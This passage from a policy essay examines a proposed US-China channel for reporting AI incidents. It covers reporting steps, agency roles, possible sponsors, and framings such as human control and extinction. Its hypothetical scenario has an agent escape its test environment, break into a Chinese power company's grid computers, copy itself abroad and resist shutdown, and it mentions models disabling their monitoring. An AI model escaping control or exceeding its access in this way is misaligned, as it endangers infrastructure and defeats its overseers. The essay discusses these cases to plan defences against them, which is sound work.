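Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, offer the most detailed design. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They want the channel to be voluntary, carry only technical facts, and stay in regular use between emergencies.

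Their definition would probably exclude the Hugging Face break-in, which needed no large-scale response. Yet cases like that are the best early evidence that developers are losing control of their systems. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren describe a method from the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows intelligence agencies' practice of watching for agreed warning signs before a crisis. Near-misses would be natural warning signs, and officials could report them in the channel's routine messages.

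Put together, these ideas suggest a procedure like the following. The time limits are only illustrations.

1. **The company tells its own government.** It reports within a few hours if a model acts without permission on computers the company doesn't control, copies itself elsewhere or disables its monitoring. Existing rules vary enormously. California's 2025 law on frontier models gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. China gives operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report serious cyber incidents.
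2. **The government decides how urgent it is.** It sends an alert if the event could harm the other country or look like an attack on it. Near-misses go into a monthly notice.
3. **A duty officer sends the alert within an hour.** It names the system's known behaviour and the networks it is using, and says whether any person ordered this and what is still unknown. It contains no model weights and blames nobody.
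4. **The other side acknowledges it within half an hour.** It then warns the companies at risk, holds back automatic counterattacks against the addresses in the alert for an agreed period, and sends back anything its own engineers can see.
5. **Both sides update each other every few hours until it ends.** They review the case together within a month.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end, with help from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. China's Foreign Ministry and its internet regulator could run the Chinese end. They prefer civilian agencies because governments tend to cut military contacts first in a dispute. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for risk-reduction diplomacy, and that China has a parallel problem. Until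 the two presidents decide which agencies are responsible, each agency can assume that another will do the work.

#### An ambiguous incident

Suppose an American company is training an agent to manage computing jobs, and the agent escapes its test environment and enters the computers of a power company in Guangdong, looking for spare processors. Engineers there see an intruder with American IP addresses moving towards the machines that balance the grid. For the first hour, they would struggle to tell whether the American government sent it, criminals are using an American model, a third country is disguising itself, or the agent is acting on its own.

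Without a communication channel, Chinese defensive software might strike back at the data centre, and American officers would see this as a Chinese attack. Jiang warned of this kind of exchange, which could escalate too fast for people to intervene.

With a channel between the two governments, the company notices the strange traffic at 2.20 and reports it at 3.00. By 3.30 an American duty officer has written to Beijing that a company has lost control of an agent, that nobody in the government directed it, and that engineers are shutting down the computers it runs on. The message lists the addresses of those computers. Chinese officials may suspect a cover story, since a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. But they can check whether the addresses match their own records and whether the intrusion stops when the Americans say it should.

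If the agent doesn't stop, the Chinese records may show that it has copied itself to a server in a third country, which the Americans could not have seen alone. That would change the response Gruetzemacher recommends. For an accident, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that engineers can reset quickly, like those used by stock exchanges. For a system that resists, he recommends escalating measures that stay in place until the threat is gone, because the system may have left dormant copies. The two governments would then have to agree on when it was safe to reconnect.

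#### Whether anybody would answer

Chinese officials did not answer American calls after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after two military planes collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the existing military line also require 48 hours' notice. AsiaOne cites the scholar Carla Freeman, who says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days.

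To fix this, Xi would have to authorise duty officers in advance to exchange technical facts without seeking approval, rather than give them a better telephone. Only he can do that, so the channel is a matter for a summit and not just for officials.

Regular contact between the American and Chinese governments would help too. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which handle notifications around the clock. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) suggests the two presidents could follow that model if they avoid its limitations. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) instead favours the model of the regular talks in which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. It would add shared definitions, reviews after each incident and company representatives. Manoj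 Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the lack of private-sector involvement was a key gap in the American proposal. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also recommends that the two governments make a habit of talking before a crisis.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks the channel's great advantage is that the two sides need only admit shared weaknesses, without having to trust each other first. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) calls it a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. The channel might stop a model's escape from leading to war, and it would give both governments a record of how often models escape. It would not slow AI development or prevent escapes.

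### Finding a sponsor

Somebody close to the leader also has to want loss of control on the agenda. Bessent is the obvious American candidate, since he can present a working channel as a success that costs American companies almost nothing. His interest would weaken if AI got in the way of a trade deal. Trump could gain from a published promise on human control of AI, which he could describe as his own idea.

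Xi benefits from holding AI talks even if they achieve nothing. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Chinese officials seem to have viewed the earlier AI dialogue, like the climate talks before it, partly as a way to stabilise the overall relationship with the United States. That makes it easier for them to start talks, and also to suspend them when relations worsen.

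James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, wants a permanent dialogue with China. *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026) reports that he said the Chinese Communist Party does not like the idea of "rogue AI agents" breaking into its computers and water utilities any more than Americans do. He cannot set a summit's agenda, but he can defend an official who puts loss of control on it. His argument is stronger than asking a rival for a favour because it appeals to what the rival already wants.

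Opponents will urge leaders to keep the issue off the agenda. A paper from the American defence think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China wants arms control on AI because it is behind and intends to cheat. That is an objection to limits that nobody can verify. It hardly applies to a communication channel, which would impose no limits.

### Pressure from other countries

Other governments can force Trump and Xi to say something in public, as France did at the Security Council and as Britain hopes to do at the G20, but getting them to agree is harder. A specialist interviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) said that China seems to use multilateral meetings for publicity and private bilateral channels for substantive talks. When it has no direct channel, it often turns to a third party. A country such as Singapore could therefore help more by carrying messages than by making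 speeches.

Some countries also control things that the two powers need. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory depends on, and the European Union can set conditions for selling AI to its citizens. Its AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general models sold there to report serious incidents. So European officials might learn of an incident at an American company that nobody has to report to Washington, and they could insist on discussing it. They may hesitate, because Trump could threaten them with tariffs.

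Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI even before the science is certain, under the precautionary principle and the human right to life. Lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires, and no court could make the American or Chinese president obey. A smaller country could at least use the argument to ask them why they have done nothing.

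Most governments have other priorities. For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts, with Latin America as their main case. The experts named lack of political priority among the main barriers to acting in advance, and ranked military uses as the most severe risk. They thought reporting incidents and agreeing on terms for risks were the most feasible steps, because neither requires anyone to share sensitive details.

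### Public appeals

At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa presented a call for governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. In October the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a call for a ban on superintelligence. More than 100,000 people signed it, including Steve Bannon, Geoffrey Hinton and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

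An appeal like this lets a politician raise the issue without seeming partisan, since Bannon and Rice share the concern. But the red lines campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline, and neither appeal influenced the texts of 2026. Most Americans share the worry but don't base their vote on it, so a president who ignores the signatories loses few votes.

Red lines suit diplomacy better than a ban on superintelligence because governments can adopt them one at a time. The American and Chinese governments have already accepted something close to a red line on AI and nuclear weapons. A ban would require them to agree on what superintelligence is. The White House has made that harder by using the word for AI of every kind, which turns the October statement into a call for Trump to ban the whole industry.

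### Whether milder words leave out the main danger

The words used to get a subject onto an agenda also affect what people do about it. In September 2023, Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the UN that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. The declaration his government negotiated at Bletchley Park five weeks later needed the agreement of 28 governments, and it mentioned catastrophic harm but not extinction.

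| Framing | Who uses it | What it helps to get discussed | What can drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Xi and, at times, Bessent | Shared principles, military decisions | Models that escape from a company |
| National security | American and Chinese security officials | Hacking, theft, alerts | Dangerous models that have attacked nobody |
| Extinction | Guterres, Hinton, many campaigners | Limits on superintelligence | The support of officials who find it far-fetched |

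The risk of human extinction gets attention. In mid-September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said that concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the summit agenda. But the same concern provoked Trump into calling such fears a conspiracy.

Loss of control can be presented as a national security problem, the kind officials know best. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI to nuclear weapons and expect countries to deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. A defence minister would understand this immediately, but might also conclude that the danger is a rival's AI and that their own country's AI needs protecting, which would make countries less likely to agree on a shared limit.

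Other writers leave out superintelligence. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing AI systems could help start a nuclear war by speeding up a crisis and overwhelming leaders with information. This argument is easier to accept than one about a runaway machine, and generals can act on it. But a government could follow all of their advice and still allow a company to lose control of a model with no military role.

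"Human control" may be the most useful phrase because the U.S. and Chinese governments can both use it. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) uses it to argue for joint research and shared definitions of urgent safety concerns. The phrase's vagueness is also a drawback, because a censor and a safety engineer can both claim to be keeping AI under human control.

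Experiments are of limited help in choosing between these framings. Hoes and Gilardi measured how much headlines about AI worried people, but not whether people would support an agreement with China. On climate change, Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath found in 2016 that stressing benefits to health, the economy or the community did little to raise Americans' support for policy. Both studies tested the public, while a summit depends on a few officials who already have views and interests. A new framing probably matters more to these officials when it lets them agree without contradicting their own president.

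Some opponents of regulation fear that non-binding statements will lead to strict rules. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and crisis channels but warns against any drift towards enforceable limits, noting that the Washington Naval Treaty and the ban on biological weapons also began with talks. Many people who fear extinction worry instead that talks will never lead to anything more. The record since 2024 gives them more support, because the Lima statement on nuclear weapons led to no further meetings and the talks of 2026 have so far produced no limit on frontier models.

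Careful definitions can partly make up for a mild framing. If the two governments defined an incident to include any AI system acting outside its developer's control, their officials would have to discuss loss of control whenever it happened, and nobody would need to mention extinction. Such a definition can support reporting and testing, but not a limit on building more capable models, because a leader who has heard only about incidents has no reason to stop a model that hasn't caused one.
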